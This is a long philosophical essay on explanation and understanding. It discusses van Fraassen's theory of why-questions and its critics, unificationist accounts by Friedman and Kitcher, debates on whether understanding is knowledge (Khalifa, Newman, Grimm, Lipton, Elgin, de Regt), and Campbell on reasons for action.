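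The story shows that the length of a shadow can be part of a good answer to why a tower is a certain height, but not that the shadow explains the height. If the sky over the terrace had been cloudy every evening since 1930, no shadow would ever have reached the terrace, and the tower would have been just as high for the same reason. The Chevalier's wish for a shadow of that length explains the height, and he had that wish before building began. Van Fraassen himself describes the story as a change from one sort of cause to another, the second being a person's desires. If so, causes come before their effects in both versions, and the story doesn't reverse the direction of explanation.

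His other example of an asymmetry shows more about what R has to do. According to atomic physics, a material has the atomic structure of sodium if and only if it has sodium's characteristic spectrum, so the two statements are true in exactly the same cases the theory allows. But physicists explain the spectrum by the structure and not the other way round, so one statement can be relevant where the other is not. Van Fraassen was inclined to conclude that logicians need a way to distinguish propositions that are true in all the same possible situations. In other words, relevance is intensional, which fits the fact that the page 5 sentence fails to explain the collapse.

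### Can any truth explain any other?

Van Fraassen places no formal limits on the relevance relation R. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that his theory therefore lets almost anything explain almost anything, and examples are easy to construct.

Let P be "The block collapsed", let X contain P and "The block stayed up", and let A be "Lima is the capital of Peru". In logic a relation is a set of pairs, so there is a relation R that connects A with this topic and contrast class and connects nothing else. The question ⟨P, X, R⟩ meets all three presuppositions, because the block collapsed, it didn't stay up, and A, the only relevant proposition, is true. So "The block collapsed rather than staying up because Lima is the capital of Peru" is a true answer to the question, and its only direct answer.

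The tests for ranking answers do not exclude the answer about Lima either, unless there are limits on K(Q). People who know that the block collapsed also know, trivially, that it is not the case that Lima is the capital of Peru and the block stayed up. This doesn't by itself imply that the block collapsed. But suppose K(Q) includes it and leaves out the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru, just as one leaves out the earthquake when judging the earthquake as an answer. Then K(Q) and A together imply that the block collapsed, so A gets the highest marks and no other answer competes with it. The same method works for any two truths.

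Kitcher and Salmon's own example, which Totherow discusses, is less artificial. A client asks an astrologer why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than on some other date or not at all that year. The relevance relation is the influence of the stars. The astrologer gives a true description of where the planets were when Kennedy was born and finds a way to derive the date from it. On van Fraassen's theory, he seems to have explained why Kennedy died on that date.

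One reply is that van Fraassen meant R to come from science. He wrote that only scientifically relevant factors are relevant to an explanation, and that a scientific explanation draws on science both for its information and for the standards by which people judge it. Since accepted science does not connect a person's death with the planets or with the capital of Peru, both answers fail. But his definitions don't include this requirement. He even allowed spells cast by witches to count as relevant to why a piece of metal warped, and relied on the ranking of answers to eliminate them. That works only if K(Q) consists of accepted science and ordinary facts, and this restriction on the context still has to be added to the theory.

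Totherow answers that a theory of explanation doesn't have to refute astrology. Whether an answer fits the theories behind a question is a separate issue from whether those theories are any good. Astrology might have been true, and ideas of good science change, so a fixed list of permitted relations could exclude future discoveries. This is a fair defense in the astrologer's case, but it doesn't help with the flagpole, where the background theory is good. R could be the relation that holds when optics lets someone calculate one thing from another, and by that relation the shadow's length explains the flagpole's height.

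Kitcher and Salmon therefore wanted R to be an objective relation, such as causation. Restricting R to dependence relations deals with the Lima, planets and shadow examples and leaves most of van Fraassen's theory in place. The context still settles the contrast class and whether the father wants to hear about the electricity or the guests. But van Fraassen wanted to account for explanation without assuming that science tells us about anything beyond what people can observe, and he would have to give up that aim to accept the restriction. On the restricted theory, a correct "because" reports a real connection between things. For someone who agrees with Kim about the metaphysical component, that is an advantage. Kim left out what an explanation has to do for the person who asks, and the restricted theory specifies much of this through the topic, the contrast class and the kind of reason wanted.

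### When a question deserves an answer

Peirce and Hempel both connected the need for explanation with surprise. Grimm objects that the squeak of a bicycle wheel may be familiar to the bicycle's owner and still need explaining. He thinks a person is puzzled by a fact together with a *foil*, an alternative that, as far as she can tell, could have been the case instead.

Grimm's main example is the tau, a particle that weighs about 3,520 times as much as an electron. The physicist Brian Greene presents this as puzzling because the number looks random. Grimm replies that a ratio of three to one would need explaining just as much. The puzzle arises because other elementary particles have other masses, so it seems a particle could have had a different one. Similarly, a farmer may wonder why a corn stalk is seven feet high when others in the field are six or eight, but he won't wonder why it isn't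 seven thousand feet high.

What people find puzzling therefore depends on what they think is possible. Grimm imagines three people who see a brick shatter a window. Adam, whom he borrows from David Hume, reasons perfectly but has just arrived on earth. As far as he knows, the window could have turned into a frog, so he has reason to wonder why it shattered instead. Harry grew up among people who believe in magic, and he may answer that someone had sprinkled the brick with newt's oil. Stan has ordinary beliefs and will say that windows can't turn into frogs.

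Van Fraassen's conditions give Stan no grounds to reject the question. The window shattered, it didn't turn into a frog, and there is a relevant truth, that a brick hit it. "Because a brick hit it" even favors shattering over the alternative as strongly as an answer could. But it is a strange answer to a question about frogs, and Stan's refusal seems better. Grimm's account adds the missing condition that the alternative must be one that could have happened.

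Grimm describes when a situation needs explaining *for someone*, and by that standard Harry's question is as good as the farmer's. Whether a question deserves an answer, though, depends on what is really possible as well as on what the asker believes. Harry would learn more from hearing that windows don't turn into frogs than from any answer that accepts the premise of his question. Grimm himself counts it as progress when people's sense of what is possible becomes more accurate.

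A question can be good even if nobody is obliged to answer it. Kareem Khalifa and Jared Millson argue in *Explanatory Obligations* that a person has to explain why something is so just when her role makes her responsible for answering that question. The town's engineer has to explain the collapse even if it bores her, while a curious tourist who knows more about brickwork does not. This seems right about who owes an explanation to whom, but whether the question makes sense is a separate matter. A teacher may owe Harry a response too, though the response should be a correction.

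### Explanations without a why-question

The engineer might finish her report before anyone has asked her anything. Van Fraassen can allow for this because he distinguishes a question, which is abstract like a proposition, from the sentence used to ask it. A report can therefore answer a question that nobody has put into words. It is less clear what settles the contrast class and the relevance relation when there is no asker. Presumably the engineer has to guess what her readers will want to know, and she might write one report for the insurers and another for the owners.

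Van Fraassen also held that a theory of explanation must be a theory of why-questions. This is too narrow, because people also explain how things happen and what things are, and their questions can't always be rephrased as why-questions. The answer to "How do bats catch insects in the dark?" is about echoes, whereas "Why do bats catch insects in the dark?" sounds like a question about their diet or their habit of hunting at night. Someone who explains what a recession is may not be answering a why-question either.

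Some how-questions ask only how a thing *could* have happened. Van Fraassen cites biologists who explain the giraffe's long neck by describing how natural selection would have produced it if food had been short, without independent evidence of the right kind of shortage. He thought such a model defends the theory of evolution against an objection by showing that the neck is consistent with the theory, but that an explanation must do more. Still, the model can help a person who could not see how such a neck could have evolved, and she is very much like Bromberger's puzzled asker.

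### Why is Roy hailing a cab?

Totherow used the theory of why-questions to argue against Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion, which holds that an event has at most one complete and independent explanation. Two friends, Smith and Jones, see Roy waving his arm in the street. Smith knows that Roy has a neurological condition that can make his arm jerk, and asks, "Why is Roy's arm flailing about?" Jones doesn't know about the condition but knows that Roy has little money, and she asks, "Why is Roy hailing a cab?"

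If Roy sits down, takes his medicine and the movement stops, then Jones's question has a false topic, and only Smith's has an answer. But suppose a cab pulls up and Roy gets in. Then Jones wants to know why he took a cab rather than walking or catching a bus. According to Totherow, a good answer must mention what Roy believed and wanted, for instance that he believed he was late for work and a cab would be quickest. His belief that he was late would answer the question even if his watch was fast and he wasn't late.

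An account of Roy's nerves and muscles might fully answer Smith's question without answering Jones's. Totherow concludes that the mental and physical explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions about the same movement. He adds that Kim's principle defeats its own purpose. Kim defended it partly by arguing that two unconnected explanations of one event leave people more puzzled than before, but if the principle rules out the mental explanation, Jones stays puzzled.

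This is a good argument that people need both kinds of answer, but a weaker one that Roy's belief helped to raise his arm, which Totherow also wants to show. He assumes that the causal role of a mental state consists in the causal explanations it provides. For Kim, the explanation depends on the causal role, so an explanation that cites a belief is correct only if the belief stands in the right relation to the movement. If Roy's nerves were enough to raise his arm, Jones's need for an answer about Roy's beliefs is a fact about Jones that does not settle whether those beliefs helped to raise it.

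Totherow calls the relevance relation in Jones's question "causal-intentional", meaning that an answer must cite beliefs and desires that brought the action about. If R can be any relation at all, he can choose this one, but then his choice is no evidence that beliefs cause anything. If R has to be a real causal relation, he must first show that Roy's belief was a cause of the movement, and Kim objected that the physical causes seem to leave the belief no causal role.

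## What understanding is and how explanations produce it

People usually ask why-questions to understand something, but philosophers have focused far more on what makes an answer correct than on what a person gains from it. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, complained that Hempel and Ernest Nagel had precise proposals about the relation between explanans and explanandum but said little about why that relation produces understanding. Others, such as Scriven and Stephen Toulmin, discussed understanding at length but were vague about the relation that produces it. Kim repeated the complaint in 1994, and Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, quotes his remark that philosophers mention understanding when they introduce their theories and then lose sight of it. Kim did not claim to have a theory of understanding himself, and wrote that "one scarcely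 knows where to begin".

Hempel deliberately left understanding out of his account of explanation. He thought that words like "comprehensible" belong to psychology, because what one person finds comprehensible another may not, and that philosophers of science should study the sense in which one thing explains another for everybody. Friedman replied that a psychological notion need not vary from person to person. Rational belief is a psychological notion too, but evidence that makes a belief rational for one person makes it rational for anyone else who has that evidence.

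He also rejected two popular ideas about what understanding is. One was Hempel's idea that we understand an event when we see that it was to be expected. This fails in cases like the falling barometer, which leads us to expect a storm but doesn't help us understand why it happens. The other, held by other philosophers, was that people understand a thing when someone relates it to familiar things. But most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding why they work, and physicists explain ordinary things, such as the reflection of light, by much stranger ones.

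### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman's own proposal starts from the kinetic theory of gases, the theory that a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From this physicists can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which connects a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If that were all they could derive, Friedman says, they would only have replaced one brute fact with another. But they can also derive Graham's law, about how fast gases spread, and how much heat it takes to warm them. They now have to accept one fact instead of three unconnected ones. The same laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws about the planets and Galileo's law about falling bodies.

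On this view, an explanation gives a person a simpler picture of the world as a whole. It can do this even if the molecules are strange and nobody knows why they obey the laws of mechanics. Friedman uses this to answer an old complaint that scientists never really explain anything because they only replace one puzzle with another. He replies that they replace several puzzles with one.

The proposal depends on counting facts, which is difficult because anyone can join three laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counts a statement as several if it has parts that people could accept on grounds that don't support the whole. Physicists can test the Boyle-Charles law (B), Graham's law (G) and the statement about heat (H) each without testing the other two.

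- Before the kinetic theory, they have to accept B, G and H, so the count is 3.
- Someone proposes the single long statement "B and G and H". Physicists can have good grounds for each part without having good grounds for the whole, so the count is still 3, and the long statement explains nothing.
- Someone proposes M, the statement that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. B, G and H follow from M, and Friedman assumes that M has no such parts. Anyone who accepts M can drop the other three from the list. The count falls to 1, and M explains B, G and H.

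Kitcher objected in 1976 that many good explanations have parts that people can accept separately. Physicists explain how a gas cools when it expands without taking in heat by combining the Boyle-Charles law with the conservation of energy. There are separate grounds for each, so on Friedman's definition the combination can't explain anything. Roche and Sober agree in *Explanation = unification?* that this refutes the definition, but they show how to repair it by counting only the consequences that need every part of the explanans. The combination of laws can then explain how the gas cools, but it still can't explain any of its own parts.

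Roche and Sober's own objection is harder to answer. Suppose two physicists, Anna and Ben, have the same evidence for M. Anna had already tested B, G and H separately. Ben has never measured a gas and believes the three laws only because they follow from M. Since he has no separate grounds for them, there is nothing for M to reduce in his case, so by Friedman's definition M explains the Boyle-Charles law for Anna but not for Ben. Roche and Sober think that whether one law explains another can't depend on what evidence a person has. This seems right, and Friedman himself wanted a theory on which explanation is objective.

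If he says instead that it is enough that somebody *could* have separate evidence for the parts, then almost every law has parts. "All ravens are black" divides into "All ravens in zoos are black" and "All other ravens are black", and an ornithologist could collect evidence for either one alone. No general law would count as a single fact or explain anything.

One could also give up Friedman's definition of explanation and keep his idea as an account of what people gain from explanations. But Ben seems to understand why gases obey the Boyle-Charles law as well as Anna does, even though only her list of unexplained facts got shorter. So a shorter list can't be all there is to understanding.

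The idea also fits single events badly, though Friedman offered it only for laws. Roche and Sober mention a red rose and a red fire hydrant. The rose is red because of its pigments and the hydrant because somebody painted it, so the right explanation of why they have the same color leaves the two facts as separate as before. The owner of the flat began with one thing she couldn't explain, the collapse of her block. The engineer's account leaves her with two unexplained facts, an earthquake and poor mortar, but she still understands the collapse better.

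### Few patterns, many conclusions

Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, kept the idea that explaining is unifying but counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is an argument with blanks in it, along with instructions for filling them. Here is a simple one from genetics:

- Each parent has one copy of each of two versions of a gene.
- One of the versions produces ___, but only in offspring with two copies of it.
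- Each parent passes on either version with a probability of 1/2.
- So the expected share of offspring with ___ is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Filling the blank with "white flowers" gives an argument about Mendel's peas, and "sickle-cell anemia" gives one about a human family. Someone who learns the pattern sees that the two cases are alike.

Kitcher considers all the arguments by which scientists could derive some of their beliefs from others. The best collection of these arguments yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided the patterns are strict enough that arguments fitting the same pattern are truly similar. He calls this collection the explanatory store, and holds that an argument explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the store.

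He uses this to deal with the flagpole, whose height a surveyor can calculate from the length of its shadow. People normally explain the size of a thing by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. Somebody planned a pole 10 meters high, workers put it up, and nothing has changed it. The same pattern works for windows, mountains and stars. Suppose there are 100 objects and 60 of them cast shadows. (The numbers are invented.)

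| Patterns in use | Number of patterns | Sizes they account for |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and history | 1 | 100 |
| Shadows | 1 | 60 |
| Both | 2 | 100 |

The origin-and-history pattern does best because using only the shadow pattern leaves out 40 objects, and using both adds a pattern but no conclusions. So the argument from the shadow doesn't belong in the store, even though its premises are true and its conclusion follows.

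A critic could reply that the shadow pattern covers everything, because even an object in the dark has a tendency to cast a shadow if somebody shines a light on it. Kitcher answers that this tendency is really a long list of different tendencies joined by "or", and he doesn't allow patterns that depend on such lists. A thin sheet of glass, for example, would cast a proper shadow only if somebody coated it first, and the gut of an embryo only if somebody unrolled it.

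Even so, the solution makes the direction of explanation depend on the wrong thing. If all 100 objects happened to cast shadows, the first two rows of the table would be tied, but the length of the shadow would still not be the reason why the pole is 10 meters high. Kitcher can reply that there is no such tie among people's actual beliefs. That is probably true, but it is an odd reason for thinking that shadows don't explain heights. He accepts the general consequence that people's ideas about what causes what come from their community's efforts to unify its beliefs, and says that children pick up these ideas as they learn to talk. Kim held the reverse, that an explanation is correct because one thing really depends on another.

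The most common objection to Kitcher comes from James Woodward, and Roche and Sober endorse it. They object that his theory counts only the most unifying derivations as explanations. We can use Galileo's law to calculate how long a stone takes to fall from a tower. Once physicists can derive this from Newton's laws, which also cover the planets, the less general argument no longer belongs to Kitcher's "explanatory store", and Galileo's law no longer explains anything about the stone. It seems more natural to say that Galileo's law still gives some understanding and that Newton's laws give more. Friedman's theory has the advantage here because it allows both to explain the same thing.

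Apart from the counting, Kitcher has a good point about what people learn when they learn a theory. He borrows Thomas Kuhn's observation that students often know all the equations in a chapter but still can't do the exercises at the end. Kitcher says they have learned the statements but not the patterns. If so, understanding involves an ability as well as true beliefs.

### The child who can repeat the explanation

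On the simplest account, a person gains understanding by coming to know a correct explanation. In *EMU Defended* ("EMU" stands for "explanatory model of understanding"), Khalifa gives a first version of this view, on which someone understands why P just when there is some Q such that she knows that Q explains P. Khalifa also claims, more broadly, that philosophers who study how people come to know explanations have already covered whatever is worth saying about scientific understanding, so no separate theory of it is needed.

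Newman (2013), in *EMU and inference*, replied by imagining that he tells his four-year-old daughter how an airplane flies. He tells her that the wing is curved on top and flat underneath, so the air moves at different speeds above and below it, and the greater pressure underneath lets the plane fly. She knows the words and trusts her father, and she memorizes the explanation as she does her picture books. But when he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she looks at him blankly. Newman says that she knows the explanation but doesn't understand it.

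Newman's philosophy students have mostly forgotten their physics, but they see that pressure is a force, so more pressure underneath will push the wing up. They can also tell that a hang-glider works the same way. A few students who have taken more physics can calculate what would happen if the wing were twice as big, but Newman thinks the philosophy students understand without being able to do this. Unlike his daughter, he argues, they know *how* to get from the pressure to the flight, a skill that no further fact could replace.

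Khalifa thinks that the students simply know more. They know that a difference in pressure explains the flight of hang-gliders as well as planes, and they know in more detail how the pressure and the flight are connected. He also points out that knowing anything takes abilities. To know a correct explanation, a person must be able to tell it from incorrect ones, so his account already includes the abilities this takes.

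The first half of this reply runs into a problem that Lewis Carroll described in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, and they can go on adding premises forever. In the same way, Newman could tell his daughter that pressure pushes and that a bigger push from below lifts things, and she could memorize these sentences, but at some point she has to put them together herself.

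Khalifa's appeal to abilities avoids the problem but brings his view close to Newman's. Both think the child lacks an ability. Khalifa counts this ability as part of knowing an explanation, so he can say that she doesn't fully know her explanation, while Newman counts it as something beyond that knowledge. Since nobody has a precise enough idea of what it takes to know an explanation, this part of the disagreement is largely about words.

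Newman's own theory has a different weakness. He thinks that a person understands an explanation when she connects its ideas by correct rules of inference. Khalifa replies that one can also use a correct rule to infer the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow. A surveyor who does this every day is skilled, but he does not thereby understand why the pole is that high. To produce understanding, the inferences have to follow how one thing depends on another.

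In a later book, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa (2017) argues that philosophers should revise the view that understanding is knowledge of an explanation but not abandon it. One revision is that understanding comes in degrees. Susan, an atmospheric physicist, and Bill, her first-year student, both understand why the sky is blue, but Susan knows many more of the factors involved and how they are related. Khalifa adds that how much understanding a person needs depends on the situation. He knows that pressing the gas pedal makes his car go, which is enough understanding for driving around Vermont but not for working in a repair shop.

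### Seeing how one thing depends on another

Philosophers often say that a person who understands "grasps" or "sees" a connection. Khalifa complains that analyzing understanding this way is "to swap out an enigma for a mystery", and he measures a person's grasp by how close it comes to scientific knowledge. Grimm, who thinks that understanding is knowledge of causes, tries to say what grasping is.

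Grimm's example of someone without understanding is a customer in a coffee shop. She sees a knee bump a table and a cup spill, but she is so absorbed in the gossip at the next table that she never connects the two. Grimm thinks that if she had, she would have seen how a change in one would have made a difference to the other. She could then answer what Woodward calls "what if things had been different" questions, for instance by saying that the coffee would have stayed in the cup if the man had kept his knee still.

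Grimm objects to Kim's propositional model on this basis. In his view, a person first grasps the relation between the things themselves, and then accepts the proposition because it describes what she has grasped. He still uses Kim's notion of dependence, and he is willing to let "cause" cover all the relations on Kim's list.

Khalifa might answer that a person who can say what would have happened just knows more propositions, which a patient child could also memorize. But someone could ask endless questions about a spilled cup, such as what would have happened if the cup had been empty or the table had been made of stone. Nobody memorizes all the answers, so a person who gets new questions right must be working them out from how the things are connected. This is why Newman's question about the hang-glider was a good test, and why grasping is less mysterious than Khalifa suggests.

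Grimm thinks that seeing even a little of the connection gives some understanding. When he chops onions and his eyes water, he understands why, because he knows that they would stop watering if he stopped chopping. A chemist understands it better because she knows that the onions release certain sulfur compounds. She can say that another vegetable with the same compounds would also make his eyes water and that an onion without them would not. Grimm argues that if only the chemist's knowledge counted as understanding, it would be hard to stop at chemistry, and people would understand almost nothing until they reached basic physics. On this view, even the boy in Pritchard's example understands something, as long as he sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound.

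A person can also seem to see connections that aren't there, as astrologers do. Grimm's answer is that people's capacity to grasp dependence is reliable only if their background beliefs are good. (How far people can trust the feeling of understanding is a question for experiments.)

Luck raises a further difficulty for the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a room full of history books, all but one of them forgeries. A reader happens to pick the accurate book and reads that the Comanches dominated the southern plains of North America in the 18th century because they were superior horsemen. Many epistemologists would say that he doesn't know this, since he could so easily have picked a forgery. Kvanvig thinks that he understands it anyway. Grimm disagreed in his dissertation, arguing that a person has to be securely related to the dependence he grasps.

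The reader's grasp of how better horsemanship could lead to dominance is no accident, but his belief that it did so in this case is true only by luck. Kvanvig's judgment is plausible if we consider the reader's grasp of the connection, but less plausible if we ask whether he has found out why the Comanches dominated the plains.

### Understanding without explanation

If understanding is grasping a correct explanation, nobody can understand something without an explanation of it. Lipton rejected this definition in his 2009 essay "Understanding without Explanation". He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations bring, such as knowing what caused an event or that it had to happen, and argued that people can get these benefits in other ways.

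One of his examples is the motion of the planets. Every couple of years Mars seems to stop, move backwards across the sky for some weeks, and then go forward again. This happens because the earth overtakes it on a faster orbit, but many people who have read the explanation understand it only when they watch a moving model or a planetarium show. They may be unable to put what they have understood into words.

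Another example is Galileo's argument that heavy and light bodies fall equally fast. Suppose a heavy stone fell faster than a light one, and the two were tied together. The light stone would hold the heavy one back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it would also fall faster. Since it can't do both, the supposition is false. Lipton thought this argument shows that the stones must fall at the same speed but doesn't explain why they do.

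He also described a boxing match in which one boxer has agreed to lose in a late round, but his opponent knocks him out before then. Someone who knows about the deal knows that he was bound to lose. But he loses because of the punch, so the deal doesn't explain his loss.

Michael Strevens's 2013 reply, "No Understanding without Explanation", holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. If an explanation doesn't have to be in words, the visitor to the planetarium fits this view, because she grasped the explanation by watching. Whether she has understanding without explanation then depends on whether "explanation" means a text or what the text is about, so the case doesn't show much about understanding.

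The stones and the boxer raise a real question, but Lipton's notion of understanding seems too wide, because knowing that something had to be so is different from knowing why it is so. Someone who reads a sum off a calculator may know that it had to come out that way without seeing why. Galileo's argument does more than this, since the reader follows the reasoning herself. But it leaves her with an excellent reason to believe that the stones fall equally fast, and she may still ask why they do. The deal shows that the boxer could not have won, but it is not the reason he lost. Anyone who said it was would also be wrong about what would have happened without it, since the punch would have landed just the same.

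### Models that are not true

Newman's example gets the explanation of flight partly wrong. A wing of almost any shape gives lift if it meets the air at the right angle, so the curved top and flat underside are not what keeps planes in the air. Some planes have wings that are equally curved on both sides, and some fly upside down. The philosophy students are right that the pressure is greater underneath, but if Newman asked them whether a plane with symmetrical wings could fly, many would probably say no. Their beliefs about flight are partly true and partly false, and it seems fair to say that they have some understanding of it.

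Scientists often use false statements deliberately. To derive the law that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, physics teachers usually treat the molecules as points that have no size and don't attract or collide with one another. Such molecules would strike each patch of the wall twice as often in half the space. No gas is like this, but students who follow the reasoning seem to understand something about real gases. This is a problem for the view that understanding is knowledge, because nobody can know something false.

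Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding doesn't have to consist of truths. A falsehood can be "true enough" if it brings out a feature that the real thing shares and its inaccuracy doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. She also argues that people can come to understand more while still believing false things. Copernicus wrongly thought the planets' orbits around the sun were circular, but he understood their motions better than astronomers who put the earth at the center.

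Henk de Regt went further in a 2015 paper, giving up the idea that understanding is a kind of knowledge. He called it a skill, the ability to use a theory to work out how things will behave. Scientists must find the theory intelligible to do this, but it doesn't have to be true. He and Dennis Dieks had earlier described the skill as recognizing a theory's typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone with a feel for the kinetic theory can tell at once that heating a sealed can of gas will raise the pressure inside.

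Strevens answers that a teacher who says the molecules of an ideal gas never collide is telling students that collisions make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume, not asking them to believe that there are none. What she is telling them is true, or very nearly, for a thin gas. The size of the molecules also makes hardly any difference until the gas is so dense that they take up much of the space, and at that point physicists stop using the model. A student who knows this has no false beliefs about gases. This seems the right account of what an expert gains from an idealized model, although beginners may take the model literally.

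It doesn't cover theories whose central claims are false. Newton explained the tides by a force that acts between the moon and the sea. According to general relativity, which has replaced his theory, gravity is the curvature of space and time, not a force. People still turn to Newton to understand the tides, and de Regt would say that they succeed. They do have something right, because the tides depend on the moon's mass and distance much as Newton said, and someone who has learned his theory will correctly predict what would happen if the moon were closer.

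Skill in using a theory doesn't seem to be enough for understanding without that much truth. Ptolemy's followers, who put the earth at the center, could predict the positions of the planets accurately, and they must have developed a feel for the theory through practice. But they couldn't understand why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, because they didn't know that this has to do with the earth's movement. De Regt can reply that they had some understanding, if only of how the planets appear. But the surveyor who works out heights from shadows has that much understanding too.

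Scientists who share van Fraassen's view that a good theory only has to be right about what people can observe will still want to say that Newton's theory helps them understand the tides. Khalifa allows this by leaving readers to decide whether the explanans must be true about unobservable things. He does require the explanandum to be approximately true and the explanans to mention something that makes a difference to it.

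### Does an explanation have to make anyone understand?

Peter Achinstein defined explaining, roughly, as saying something with the intention of making a thing understandable. This definition covers the engineer's report even if nobody reads it, because she meant it to be understood. But it can't be combined with Khalifa's account, on which understanding is knowing a correct explanation, because each notion would then be defined in terms of the other. Anyone who defines explaining in terms of understanding needs an account of understanding that doesn't rely on explanation.

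Grimm defines understanding in terms of dependence. He argues for starting from understanding because philosophers already use it to test theories of explanation. They reject Hempel's account because the length of a pole's shadow doesn't help anyone understand the pole's height. Salmon used the same test against van Fraassen. Two brown-eyed parents are more likely to have a brown-eyed child than a blue-eyed one, so on van Fraassen's view the brown eyes are easier to explain. Salmon objected that people understand both outcomes equally well, or equally badly.

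A test can show that something is so without making it so. A thermometer reading can show that a patient has a fever, but it doesn't cause the fever. The shadow doesn't explain the height because the height doesn't depend on it, and for the same reason nobody can come to understand the height from it. If that is right, dependence comes first, as Kim thought, and a person understands when she grasps it. Kim also said that an explanation must improve what people know, and Grimm's account supplies some of the detail he left out. The person must be able to tell, at least roughly, how the effect would have been different if the cause had been.

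Giving people understanding still seems to be what explanations are for, not just something they often happen to do. When the owners of the flats complain that the engineer's report is too technical, they are saying that it is a bad explanation for them, not that it is incorrect or isn't an explanation. A cook might complain about a blunt knife in the same way, because knives are for cutting, even when they cut nothing. The purpose of an explanation can also differ from its writer's motive, since the engineer may have written her report only because the insurers were paying.

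The technical report is still an explanation because it would give understanding to a reader who knew enough about buildings, just as a blunt knife is still a knife because somebody could sharpen it and cut with it. But "The event that caused the collapse caused the collapse" would give no reader understanding, however much she knew, because it identifies what the collapse depended on only as whatever caused it.

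## Campbell on reasons for action and several explanations of one event

The owner of the flat understands why her block fell when she grasps how the fall depended on the earthquake and the poor mortar. When people want to understand what someone did, they usually ask for reasons. Jones saw Roy get into a cab and understood why when she learned that he thought he was late for work. In a 2017 paper, Neil Campbell, a philosopher at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, argued that reasons and laws produce understanding in different ways.

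### A choice that could go either way

Some philosophers think that a choice is free only if nothing beforehand settled how it would go. Richard Double objects that a person's reasons can't then explain the choice. On his principle, a person's reasoning R explains a choice C only if it makes C more likely than not:

P(C given R) > P(not C given R)

This is a weaker version of Hempel's expectability, with a threshold of 1/2 instead of a probability close to 1.

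Robert Kane, who defends free will of this kind, replied with cases of people torn between two choices. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees a man attack somebody in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting because her career depends on it. Suppose that, given everything on her mind, the chance of each choice is 1/2. Then on Double's principle her reasons can't explain her choice, whichever it is. Kane thinks they can, because if she stops, she does it out of concern for the victim, and if she walks on, she does it for her career. Either way she acts for a reason, unlike someone whose arm twitches.

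Kane seems right if the question is simply why she stopped, because her concern for the victim shows the point of stopping. But if someone asks why she stopped rather than walking on, her concern doesn't answer the question, since she would have been just as concerned if she had walked on. Kane can accept that this question has no answer, just as physicists accept that the question about the uranium atom has none.

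Campbell thinks Double is wrong to measure every explanation by probability. Campbell's example is a man who wraps his head in foil. Anyone who sees him will be baffled until they learn he thinks that a neighbor is reading his thoughts by radio and that foil stops radio waves. His behavior then makes sense, because wrapping his head is the thing to do for someone with his beliefs and desires.

When a man wraps his head in foil, his action can make sense even though he has no good reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which really favor an action, from motivating reasons, which the person takes to favor it. The man has no normative reason to use the foil, because nobody is listening to his thoughts. His motivating reason is that it will keep them private. The entry adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action without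 necessarily justifying or motivating it. For example, an illness may explain the man's behavior, but he doesn't act with the illness in mind.

Probability seems to have little to do with how the motivating reason helps make the man's behavior intelligible. Suppose a psychiatrist reports that nine out of ten patients who take a certain drug wrap their heads in whatever is at hand. Someone who heard this would expect the behavior but still see no point in it. Most people who worry about the privacy of their thoughts never wrap their heads in foil, yet the worry helps make the man's behavior intelligible. Double could reply that the man's full reasoning, including his trust in foil, makes the wrapping likely. That may be so, but an onlooker sees the point of the foil without having any idea how likely the wrapping was.

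A reason can make sense of an action without being the reason the person acted. The man may believe all this about his neighbor but be wrapping his head to win a bet. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that people draw this distinction all the time, and that the reason a person acts for is the one that causes the action. Campbell accepts this, so he needs an account in which reasons cause actions but don't explain them the way laws do.

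### Four pairings

The starting point is Davidson's later view that mental events cause physical events, that a strict law covers any two events related as cause and effect, and that no strict law mentions beliefs, desires or anything else mental. It follows that a mental event that causes something must also be a physical event, with a physical description under which a strict law covers it. Davidson called this view anomalous monism, where "anomalous" means "not subject to strict laws" and "monism" means that there is only one kind of event.

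Let *c* be the man's becoming convinced that the neighbor is listening, and let *e* be his wrapping his head. On Campbell's scheme, each event has a mental and a physical property, so there are four ways to pair a property of the cause with a property of the effect.

| Property of the cause | Property of the effect | Does the pairing explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Being a fear that someone is reading his thoughts | Being an attempt to keep his thoughts private | Yes, because the attempt is reasonable in the light of the fear |
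| Being activity in certain nerve cells | Being certain contractions of his arm muscles | Yes, because a law connects them |
| Being a fear that someone is reading his thoughts | Being certain contractions of his arm muscles | No |
| Being activity in certain nerve cells | Being an attempt to keep his thoughts private | No |

The mixed pairings fail because neither rationality nor, if Davidson is right, a strict law connects the mental member of each pair with the physical one. The man's fear gives him a reason to cover his head, but no reason to contract a particular muscle by a particular amount. The activity in his nerve cells isn't a reason for protecting anything.

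Campbell thinks that his scheme stays within Kim's explanatory realism. The conviction really caused the wrapping, so both matched pairings rest on an objective relation, and someone who blames a bet nobody made is still wrong. The scheme adds an account of what makes a description of the cause illuminating, which Kim had left open. It works much like the requirement that an explanation have the form "*c*'s being F explains *e*'s being G", which dealt with the earthquake sentences. Campbell had moved in this direction in 2010, when he suggested that Kim could answer Marras by separating whether an explanation is true from whether it is adequate.

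The claim that mixed pairings never explain is too strong. Fear explains why a person's heart beats faster, and six glasses of wine may explain why he made a foolish bet. These explanations rest on rough generalizations, but so do many explanations in medicine and meteorology. The weaker claim that mixed pairings don't show the point of an action seems right, and it is enough for Campbell's argument against Double.

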